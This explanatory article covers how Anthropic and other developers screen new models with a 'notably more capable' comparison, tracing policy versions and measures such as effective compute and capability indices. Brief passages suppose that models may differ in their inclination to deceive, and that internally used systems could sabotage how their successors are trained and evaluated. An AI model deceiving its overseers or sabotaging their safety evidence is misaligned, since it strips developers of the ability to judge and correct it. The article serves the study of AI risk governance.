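# "Notably more capable" tests: how frontier AI developers decide whether a new model needs a full safety assessment

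## What does a "notably more capable" test decide?

AI developers use a "notably more capable" test to decide whether a new model needs its own full safety assessment. The test compares the new model with an earlier one. The phrase comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which used it in its safety policy from October 2024 to February 2026. Other developers make similar comparisons under other names.

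When a new model is ready, or nearly ready, its developer can spend weeks testing whether it could, say, help an amateur make a biological weapon. Or the developer can argue that a predecessor's test results still apply because the new model is not much better. Anthropic set the threshold for new testing at a fourfold gain in "effective compute" (a measure that expresses better performance as the increase in training compute that would have produced it) or six months of accumulated improvements. Below that threshold, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), "no further testing is necessary". Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.1 below it in August 2025.

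### Policies, thresholds and tests

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. The idea came from the research nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) in 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. By March 2026, eleven other companies had similar policies, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. It also notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had built on these policies.

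Most of these policies centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which the developer's existing safeguards would no longer be enough. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

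To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test it on tasks related to the harm in question. Sometimes they test an easier skill that a dangerous model would need first. For its thresholds on automated AI research, Anthropic tested whether a model could do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software engineering tasks on its own, and treated failure as enough to conclude that the model had not reached the thresholds.

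A low score can mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing it out with better prompts, tools and fine-tuning is called elicitation. Anthropic committed to testing versions of its models that have not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and to accounting for the help that a realistic attacker could get from expert prompting and added software.

Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer applies after a model's initial large-scale training. It can continue after the tests end, because a customer may fine-tune the model or someone may steal a copy and improve it. An assessment therefore has to allow for a model somewhat more capable than the one tested.

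In Anthropic's 2025 version of a comprehensive assessment, staff had to map how someone could use the model to do catastrophic harm, run the evaluations, show that serious elicitation had not produced dangerous results, and forecast how far scores would rise before the next round. They then wrote a report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, and those two made the decision.

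### The inference behind the screen

A screening comparison replaces that work with a short argument: the developer judged the reference model (the one it uses for comparison) safe enough, and the new model is not much more capable, so the earlier judgment still holds.

The argument is reasonable, and people rely on similar ones whenever a manufacturer changes a minor part in a product that has already passed inspection. But the conclusion does not follow from those two statements alone. It needs three premises:

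1. The earlier judgment was right.
2. The comparison covers the capabilities that matter for the risk.
3. People will use the new model in the same ways as the reference model, behind the same safeguards.

The earlier judgment carries over only if it left enough margin for the gains that the screen lets through. Suppose the reference model has capability *c*, the threshold is *T*, and the screen lets through any gain smaller than *g*. A new model can then have a capability of almost *c* + *g* without a fresh assessment. So the developer needs to have shown that *c* + *g* is below *T*, which is a stronger claim than that *c* is. Anthropic's 2025 policy reflected this. Its staff had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even after widely accessible improvements, and if a model was barely below the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less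 than the usual fourfold step.

Estimating that margin is hard. In a review of its policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin then in force, because its techniques could not give confident predictions (policy updates page, Anthropic, 2026). Some of its evaluations had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

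A more recent case is METR's external *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which is based on extensive non-public data about the models that Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible, though not proven, that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a developer screened its next model by comparing it with one of these, that doubt would apply to the new model along with the finding of low risk.

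The premise about coverage fails when the comparison omits a capability that has changed, or hides the change in an average. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. A hypothetical model might score the same as its predecessor in three equally weighted fields but jump from 20 to 60 per cent in a fourth. Its average would rise by only ten points. If the fourth field were virology, the decision about a full assessment should not rest on that average.

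For some thresholds, comparing two models cannot show whether the threshold has been met, however good the tests. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one way to meet the threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, where automation is a plausible cause. Measuring pace requires a series of models and the time between them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November 2026. On 9 November, the company wrote that it did not believe its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met this threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible, because a developer could correctly find each new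 model only a little better than the last while these improvements came twice as often.

Risk also depends on how a model is used. Anthropic's 2026 policy has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have only "moderate capacity" to act on their own and for subterfuge. A model can move towards that threshold without becoming more capable if staff who used to ask it questions now let it run training experiments overnight. For this reason, Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports must cover any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Safeguards can also change, for example when a developer starts to let customers fine-tune a model that they could previously only query. Two equally capable models may also differ in their inclination to deceive, which a capability score would not measure.

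### What the new model is compared with

The reliability of the inference depends a good deal on which earlier model the new one is compared with. From 2024 to 2026, Anthropic used the last model that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, which prevents small gains from adding up unnoticed. Suppose each release has three times the effective compute of the one before. A developer that compared each model only with its immediate predecessor would never reach the fourfold threshold, and its third release would have 27 times the effective compute of the last model it had fully assessed. If it used the last fully assessed model instead, the second release would have nine times that model's effective compute and would trigger an assessment.

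A developer can also use its own most capable model as the reference. Anthropic's 2026 policy comes close to this. It compares a new model with all the models whose risks the company has publicly analysed, and a model that clearly exceeds all of them exceeds the strongest. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic made a simpler promise of the same type, to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded that one. Limiting the comparison to analysed models is important because the strongest model might itself have skipped a full assessment after a similar comparison. The new model would then be cleared on the basis of an assessment that was never done. The strongest model overall may also be weaker than the new one in some particular field.

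The remaining option is the external frontier, meaning the most capable models from any developer at the time. This suits a company whose models are behind that frontier. METR has drafted a template policy for such developers. It starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations and a general capability threshold, and leaves thresholds for specific hazards until later. The reasoning is that a model much less capable than those already in use elsewhere probably adds little danger. But the developer then relies on other companies' judgments, and on safeguards that it may not have. For example, a rival may protect its model with filters and access controls, while the developer releases the new one as a file that anyone can download and modify.

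### What the result can trigger

Under the 2024 to 2026 standard, a positive result led to testing. Under the 2026 policy, it leads to publication. When Anthropic publicly deploys a "significantly more capable" model, a term the policy does not define, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks without waiting for the next Risk Report. These reports come out every three to six months and cover every publicly deployed model. In 2025, wrongly deciding that a model fell below the standard could mean that nobody ran the full set of tests, whereas in 2026 the immediate effect is that outsiders wait some months for the analysis.

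Comparison could also lead to a pause in training. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could yet provide, the 2025 policy barred the company from training others of "comparable or greater" capability until the security was in place. Staff were to monitor each new model during its initial training and stop when it reached the same effective compute as the model that needed the security. Ordinary testing used a threshold of four times the reference model's effective compute. The stricter threshold for a pause makes sense because the new model was being compared with one already known to need more protection, rather than one Anthropic had found safe enough. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in the February 2026 rewrite.

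A narrower restriction, on the use of a finished model, followed that November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for laws that would include speed limits on AI systems improving their own successors. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's voluntary first step, under which Anthropic will not use a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for research on making later models more capable until 14 days after training it. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the period hopelessly short. Taken by itself, the quoted phrase could also mean surpassing either Anthropic's own best model or the best model from any developer, and the two readings would trigger the 14-day period on different occasions.

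### Why developers screen, and how a screen can go wrong

Full assessments are slow. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a target of finishing them about a month after a model reached the "notably more capable" line. The original policy required evaluations every three months, but in 2024 the company finished a round three days late because its teams were still refining their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A month of expert work per model is a heavier burden when models arrive more often, and repeating it for a minor update may teach the testers very little. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, one risk analysis might cover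 a broad category of models, so the developer would not need a new one for each release.

Screening can err in either direction. It can send a harmless model to a full assessment, which takes staff time and perhaps delays a release. This may also reduce safety if the same experts have to hurry their work on a model that needed it more. Screening can also pass a model that has crossed a threshold, and the developer then releases it with safeguards meant for a weaker one. For the weapons threshold described above, Anthropic's 2025 policy would have called for defences against persistent misuse and against theft of the model by criminals. If screening missed the crossing, the model would lack those defences, and withdrawing it from service would not remove any stolen copies.

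Lowering the cut-off, for example from fourfold to twofold, would catch more dangerous models but also lead to more needless assessments. Needless assessments are easier to notice than missed dangers because they produce reports that find nothing alarming. When a dangerous model falls below the cut-off, nobody runs the tests that would reveal the danger.

Anthropic's 2025 rules treated uncertainty differently in the initial screen and the comprehensive assessment. By default, a model skipped the comprehensive assessment unless it was demonstrably "notably more capable". In a comprehensive assessment, if staff could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it. Two provisions could add assessments to those the screen required, but not cancel them. The six-month limit applied however small the measured gain, and the Responsible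 Scaling Officer could also choose to order a full assessment.

Incentives partly determine whether a developer uses such discretion. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's admission that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause. The same incentive plausibly affects the screen, which comes one step earlier. A needless assessment uses the developer's time and money, whereas a missed danger would mostly harm people outside the company.

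## How has Anthropic worded the test since 2023?

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Two of them changed the test fundamentally. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made it a separate step before any full assessment, and version 3.0, in February 2026, tied it to a duty to publish. Later revisions of version 3 changed which models Anthropic has to write about, although the edits look minor.

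### The testing schedule of 2023

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) had no separate screening step. It addressed catastrophic risks, meaning large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted its models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. If a model showed the dangerous capabilities of a higher level, Anthropic would not deploy it or train a more powerful one until certain safeguards were in place.

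To notice such capabilities in time, Anthropic tested "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve", according to its statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit. Staff had to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months, since fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model without more large-scale training. Either condition was enough to require the tests, so nobody first had to judge whether the new model had improved enough to need them.

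Anthropic paired the fourfold interval with a sixfold buffer. It meant its tests to give warning while a model would still need six times its effective compute to reach the dangerous level. If the tests worked, a model that passed could grow fourfold in effective compute before the next round and still be short of that level by a factor of 1.5.

### The two-step test of 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. It divided assessment into a preliminary stage, in which staff applied the "notably more capable" test, and a comprehensive one. Versions 2.1 and 2.2, in the spring of 2025, dealt with thresholds and security and did not change this test. In version 2.2, Anthropic used the fourfold gain to define when a model was "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains".

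The other criterion was six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning, better prompting or added software. Anthropic used a fixed period because it had no measure of how much these improved a model. The test applied to existing models as well as new ones, since such improvements also help models already in use. Anthropic could therefore have to reassess a model six months after releasing it, even if it had never retrained the model.

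These criteria could miss a large, rapid gain in capability. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during a model's initial training, so it was unclear whether the measure included gains from later reinforcement learning. If more reinforcement learning made a model far better at finding software vulnerabilities ten weeks after a comprehensive assessment, the model would be "notably more performant" in the ordinary sense. But it might not meet Anthropic's definition of the phrase, and six months would not have passed. The Responsible Scaling Officer could still order an assessment but would not have to.

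Anthropic lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six in response to its first year under the policy. It cited the round that finished three days late and the old policy's ambiguous definition of the interval. In the changelog, it added that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. The three-day delay is a weak reason to double the interval. The point about quality is stronger, because a test that fails to bring out a skill will probably fail again when staff repeat it three months later. Still, the longer interval let six months of improvements, rather than three, build up between assessments.

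In the same revision, Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts of how much a model's results would improve, because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. That was candid, but the buffer had made the fourfold step look safe. A gain of just under fourfold is harmless if the last assessed model was six times short of a threshold, but possibly dangerous if it was three times short.

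### A stricter comparison for training

Anthropic's commitment to pause training also used effective compute, but with a much lower cut-off. It applied when a model needed the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects against theft by criminals and most other non-state attackers, and Anthropic could not yet meet that standard. Anthropic would then pause training of models with "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined in a footnote as 1x or more in effective compute.

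Under the ordinary fourfold cut-off, staff could have trained a new model with almost four times the effective compute of the one that needed protection, leaving a much more capable model for thieves to steal.

Training could resume once the security standard was in place and Anthropic had established that it was sufficient for the new model, even if the protections against misuse by customers were not ready. That makes sense, since a model can be stolen before its release but customers can't misuse it until they have access. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025, so there was no longer an immediate reason for such a pause. Version 3.0 has no equivalent of the 1x test.

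### The promise about Claude Opus 4.5

Before Anthropic replaced the "notably more capable" test, it had begun using a comparison that led to a report instead of an assessment. Under the 2025 policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had contained the risks from misaligned goals. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but ruling the level out was becoming harder and required assessments that were more subjective than the company liked.

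So Anthropic stopped relying on those assessments alone and promised sabotage risk reports on models "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026.

The comparison was useful when a threshold was hard to judge. Staff who were unsure whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher could still tell that it was better than Opus 4.5. Because the reference model was fixed, any frontier model that clearly beat Opus 4.5 needed a report, however little it improved on its immediate predecessor. Anthropic's statement of the promise does not define "clearly", and the promise covered only sabotage, so a large gain in biology would not have led to a report on biology.

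### From a duty to test to a duty to publish

Two weeks later, version 3.0 made a similar arrangement the general rule. In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic said its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. In doubtful cases, the company had applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

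This weakened the case for the old test. In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to decide whether a model was safely below each threshold. If the evidence cannot settle that, the company learns less by repeating the assessment whenever a model improves fourfold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) requires each periodic Risk Report to include evaluations of the capabilities and behaviour of every model it covers, though staff may analyse similar models together if they justify the grouping. If Anthropic releases a model between reports that it determines is "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must publish a separate discussion. The discussion can appear in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model at release.

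Anthropic still has to test its models, but the comparison now determines only whether it publishes an extra analysis. The policy doesn't require any particular tests for that analysis or make any safeguard depend on its result.

Anthropic removed the phrase "risk-relevant domains" from the comparison along with the numerical definition. The wording therefore leaves unclear whether a model that improved greatly in virology but hardly at all elsewhere would count as "notably more capable."

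### What changed between versions 3.0 and 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) kept the comparison for public models but changed the one for models that only Anthropic's staff use. Both comparisons had changed by version 3.4. The table shows which models require an off-cycle analysis, which Anthropic publishes between Risk Reports.

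| Version | Publicly deployed model | Internally deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (24 February 2026) | Significantly more capable than "any of the models covered in the most recent Risk Report" | Could pose significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models |
| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | Same as 3.0 | Could pose significant risks beyond those of models in a prior Risk Report |
| 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Significantly more capable than all models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | Could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all models for which Anthropic has publicly analysed such risks |

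The wording in the last row very probably dates from version 3.3, of 26 May. In the changelog, Anthropic lists a refined approach to off-cycle updates under that version, and none of the five changes under 3.4 concerns such updates. Version 3.2 dealt only with the role of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

For public models, the new wording enlarged the group that a model has to beat. Suppose a Risk Report in February covers model A. In April, Anthropic releases B, which is significantly better than A, and analyses its risks in the system card. In May it releases C, which is slightly better than B. Version 3.0 requires a separate discussion of C, because the latest Risk Report covers only A. The later wording does not, because B now counts too, so Anthropic avoids explaining nearly the same thing twice. The new wording also removes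 an ambiguity, since "any of the models" could have meant that beating the weakest one was enough.

The drawback is a weaker standard for the reference models. Before 2026, a model could become the reference only after a comprehensive assessment. Now a public analysis of its risks is enough, and the policy doesn't specify how thorough that analysis must be. Read literally, the policy allows a model to be the reference even if Anthropic has analysed only one of three risks: chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, or automated research. If a model's system card covered only weapons, Anthropic could then skip the analysis of its successor, even if the successor's main danger was automated research. Anthropic may well not intend that reading.

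The required analysis has become somewhat broader. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 required Anthropic to discuss how the new model affected the latest Risk Report. Version 3.4 requires it to analyse the model's relevant risks, and lists their effect on earlier analyses only as an example of what this could include.

### Models that Anthropic uses only internally

For internal models, the test compares risks instead of capabilities. Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage to come at first mainly from systems that AI companies use extensively themselves, because these systems could influence how their successors are trained and what evidence staff use to judge their safety. That risk depends on a model's access as well as its skill, so comparing capabilities alone would miss part of it.

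The change in version 3.1 could loosen or tighten the requirement. For example, Anthropic might describe a strong internal model, X, in a Risk Report and then begin to use a similar model, Y. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to discuss Y within 30 days if both models posed risks well beyond those of its public models. Under 3.1 it did not, because a report already covered X. But if Y was only as risky as a public model released since the last report, 3.1 could require a discussion where 3.0 did not. Anthropic's changelog for 3.1 does not mention this change and describes the revision as mostly clarification.

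The wording in version 3.4 is narrower, covering only misalignment and automated research. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 covered the risks behind all of the policy's capability thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. The changelog gives no reason for leaving weapons out. One possible reason is that outsiders cannot ask an internal model for help with a weapon, though they might steal the model. Version 3.4 also requires a model's risks to significantly exceed those already reported, whereas under 3.1 a model could count if its risks were significant and exceeded the reported ones somewhat.

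Version 3.4 also makes it less certain that the 30-day duty covers every model Anthropic deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, the duty applied to every internal model that belonged in a Risk Report, which always included these models. Version 3.4 still requires Risk Reports to include them, but it states the 30-day duty separately and does not mention them there. Anthropic could therefore argue that such a model can wait for the next report if its risks do not significantly exceed those the company has already analysed. In every version, the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model meets the test, which may be well after staff start using it.

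### Should the trigger have a number?

Anthropic had some good reasons not to give "significantly" a number. When it adopted the fourfold standard, it called effective compute a fairly new concept, described how to track it as an open research question, and said that it might replace the measure. A cut-off in such a measure looks more exact than it is, because staff could hardly tell a 4.1-fold gain from a 3.9-fold one. A person judging without a formula can also take account of a sudden jump in one field.

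The company had made a similar argument about its dangerous-capability tests in 2024. It stopped specifying them in advance because its most accurate tests changed often, and fixed ones might miss new risks or be too cautious. Williams and Freund, who first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive about it, think safety policies must keep changing as capabilities and risks grow. They would also rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it will not follow.

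The main argument for a number is that other people can check it. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, compared version 1.0 with British government guidance. They called the policy a commendable first step but wanted verifiable thresholds, stated as absolute levels of risk. One of Anthropic's tentative thresholds compared the risk of misuse with AI to the risk without it. They objected that the risk without AI can fluctuate and that studies disagree about it, so a company could pick the baseline that suits it. They also wanted outsiders to verify individual test results as well as the methods.

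Their objection was about thresholds for danger, but it also applies to the 2026 comparison. The group of reference models grows with every analysis Anthropic publishes, and the company decides what counts as significantly better than all of them. If it decides a model does not meet that standard, the policy does not require it to publish its reasons.

The old test was also hard to check, since outsiders could not calculate Anthropic's effective compute, but they could count six months from an assessment if they knew its date. The 2026 policy requires a Risk Report at least every six months, which limits the harm that a vague trigger can do. But since version 3.4, a report need only cover models that Anthropic had deployed by a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released a model the day after that date and judged it not significantly more capable, about seven months could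 pass before a Risk Report covered it. Until then, outsiders might have only the model's system card.

On balance, the lack of a numerical threshold does less harm now that the test determines only whether Anthropic must publish an analysis. But Anthropic could still have combined a number with judgment, as its 2024 policy did. It could have kept a numerical minimum for publication, using whatever measure it trusted most. Any gain above that minimum would have required an analysis, even if staff thought the model unremarkable.

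## How can the gap between two models be measured?

To find that one model is four times better than another, a developer needs a scale that covers both. Anthropic has used two such scales. Its policies from 2023 to 2026 used effective compute, and in 2026 it began to publish a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Both scales work well enough for models that are far apart, but they are much less reliable for the smaller gaps that matter in a screening comparison, because a plausible error in either is about as large as a fourfold gain.

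### Effective compute

If a developer keeps its training method fixed and adds compute, performance usually improves along a smooth curve. Effective compute uses that curve as a ruler. The developer trains a baseline family of models at several sizes and fits a curve to the results. The curve can show the score on a test, or the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The developer then reads off two amounts of compute: *A*, at which the baseline family would match the reference model, and *B*, at which it would match the new one. The gain in effective compute is

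*K* = *B* / *A*

and Anthropic's cut-off was *K* = 4.

For example, suppose a baseline family scores 40 per cent on a test after 10²⁴ computing operations of training and gains ten points with each tenfold increase. The reference model belongs to this family and scores 50 per cent, so *A* is 10²⁵. The new model scores 57 per cent. The baseline family would need about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to score 57, so *K* is 5 and the new model is due a comprehensive assessment. If the new model's training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the extra compute accounts for a factor of 2, and better algorithms or data account for the remaining factor of 2.5.

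On this scale the fourfold line is only six points above the reference model, so small errors in the score become large errors in *K*. *K* is 3.2 if the new model's true score is 55, and 7.9 if it is 59. The slope of the curve matters as much. If each tenfold increase adds 12 points, a seven-point gain gives a *K* of only 3.8, and the model does not need the assessment. If the new model is better than every model in the baseline family, the developer also has to extend the curve beyond its data.

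The result also depends on the choice of tests. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets, and the weights can determine the result. Suppose a new model's gain is eightfold in coding and twofold in science, and that scores in both fields rise equally fast with compute. With equal weights, the combined gain is exactly fourfold. It is 3.5-fold if coding counts for 40 per cent and 4.6-fold if coding counts for 60 per cent. It's hard to see what a neutral choice would be, since a heavy weight on coding suits a threshold for automated AI research and a heavy weight on science suits one for weapons. Anthropic's definition does not fix the weights or the shape of the curve.

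### How long does a fourfold gain take?

The fourfold and six-month criteria represent the same amount of progress if effective compute grows 16-fold a year, which is fourfold every six months. If it grows by a factor of *g* a year, a fourfold gain takes 12 × ln 4 / ln *g* months.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to a fourfold gain | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 9x | 7.6 months | 3x |
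| 15x | 6.1 months | 3.9x |
| 81x | 3.8 months | 9x |

The first row uses an example from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, giving 9x growth. The last row extends that example to a year of doubled progress, which would fit two years of growth into one and give 81x (9 × 9). Growth of 15x could come from a combination such as a fivefold increase in compute and a threefold increase in efficiency.

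*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year, but the true rate is poorly known. The paper's range across three model families runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. If training compute also triples each year, a fourfold gain in effective compute could take anywhere from 3.3 to 15 months.

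At the slower rates in the table, the six-month criterion would normally have been met before the fourfold one. The fourfold criterion mattered mainly when a developer trained a much larger model soon after an assessment, or when progress sped up. At the rate in the last row, a developer that used only the six-month criterion would allow a ninefold gain before the next assessment.

### Putting a number on post-training

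The six-month criterion covered post-training, for which Anthropic had no measure. A candidate did exist. Ten months before Anthropic adopted the two-step test, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had proposed the "compute-equivalent gain", which applies the logic of effective compute to a single technique:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute *C*.
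2. Add the technique, such as access to a web browser, and measure again.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the technique would need to match the better result.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

The researchers used only published results, so many of their figures are lower bounds. One of these is for Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to a more than twentyfold increase in training compute. The fine-tuning used about 0.1 per cent as much compute as Toolformer's original training.

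Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above fivefold on at least one test. Gains of that size would make a model "notably more capable" if they held across tasks, but they were often narrow. When researchers at Google fine-tuned a model on carefully cleaned scientific papers, the estimated gain was 1,700-fold on MATH, a set of competition problems, but fivefold on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. Having the model also answer each problem many times and submit its most common answer raised the estimates to 1,200,000-fold and sixfold. Davidson and colleagues called some of these values implausibly high and suspected that the problem was the assumption that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. They also warned that a fivefold gain on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute.

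Anthropic's use of the calendar was crude because it meant assuming that six months of post-training are always worth about the same. But it was defensible, because if Anthropic had added compute-equivalent gains to effective compute, the result would have depended almost entirely on which benchmark it chose.

That assumption failed when developers began to use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. The gain can be roughly estimated using figures from Ho and colleagues. On their capability scale, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 1.77 and its early reasoning model o1 scores 2.28. Multiplying training compute by *K* adds about 0.168 × ln *K* to a model's score, so the difference of 0.51 is equivalent to about 21 times the compute. Their three estimates of the coefficient range from 0.12 to 0.20, which gives a range of 13 to 70 times.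 This calculation assumes that the two models had similar initial training. It also attributes the whole gain to reinforcement learning, including any part due to other differences, such as the extra computation that o1 uses for each answer. OpenAI released the models about seven months apart, so if most of the gain came from post-training, post-training added far more than the equivalent of a fourfold increase in compute in that time.

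### How a capability index works

An index does not require a baseline family, and it uses the many benchmark scores that developers and testers already publish. These scores are hard to compare directly because different models have scores on different tests, and 60 per cent on a hard test may be more impressive than 90 per cent on an easy one. Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Epoch AI, therefore estimate the capability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. Epoch uses the same approach, on a rescaled range, for its public Epoch Capabilities Index.

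The model has one equation:

score = σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. If capability equals difficulty, the score is 50 per cent. On a benchmark with *D* = 2 and *a* = 2, a model with a capability of 2.5 would score 73 per cent.

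A computer estimates these numbers by starting every capability and difficulty at zero, then adjusting them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, to zero.

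GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5, in its "high" reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The calculation uses no dates or compute figures, so it does not assume this steady rise.

A fourfold increase in compute adds about 0.23 units (0.168 × ln 4). At 0.55 units a year, that is about five months of frontier progress, or 3.6 to 6 months across the three estimates of the multiplier. This is a second, independent sign that Anthropic's two criteria described similar amounts of progress. However, the multiplier comes entirely from Meta's older Llama models and may not hold for a frontier model in 2026.

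It is also a small distance on the scale. When the paper appeared, the ten strongest models were within about 0.2 units of one another. OpenAI's GPT-5 was 0.14 units above o3, both in their high settings, a gap equivalent to about 2.3 times the compute. By this measure alone, a developer with o3 as its reference model would not have had to assess GPT-5 in full.

The paper also acknowledges that one number cannot describe a model completely. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found that the most important pattern in the scores after general capability was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which it called "Claudiness". An index can therefore hide a jump in one field, just as a weighted average can.

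The mix of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count roughly twice, even though the models had not changed. The collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Ho and colleagues suggest that users choose benchmarks suited to their purpose, or give more weight to those they trust most. A developer could build an index from biology or cyber tests alone, but the fit would work only if there were enough such tests with enough models in common.

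### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic introduced its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The AECI uses Epoch's method and adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, with results for about 300 models. Anthropic set the scale so that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. Few models and tests link the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with Epoch's.

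To estimate uncertainty, Anthropic repeats the calculation 100 times, each time with a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95 per cent of the results. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, that model scored 162.1, with a range from 158.0 to 167.3, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3, with a range from 157.3 to 165.4. Anthropic called the two statistically indistinguishable, although the Opus 5 score was nominally the highest Anthropic had measured.

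Those ranges are eight to nine points wide, which is large for a screening comparison. A comment on the essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's figure for the earlier trend, about 13.6 AECI points a year. At that rate, a fourfold gain would be roughly six to nine points if it takes between five and 7.6 months. A new model could therefore be fourfold better than its reference model and their ranges could still overlap. A developer could measure the gap more precisely by calculating the difference between the two models in each of the 100 repetitions, since a set of benchmarks that happens to raise one model's score will often raise the other's.

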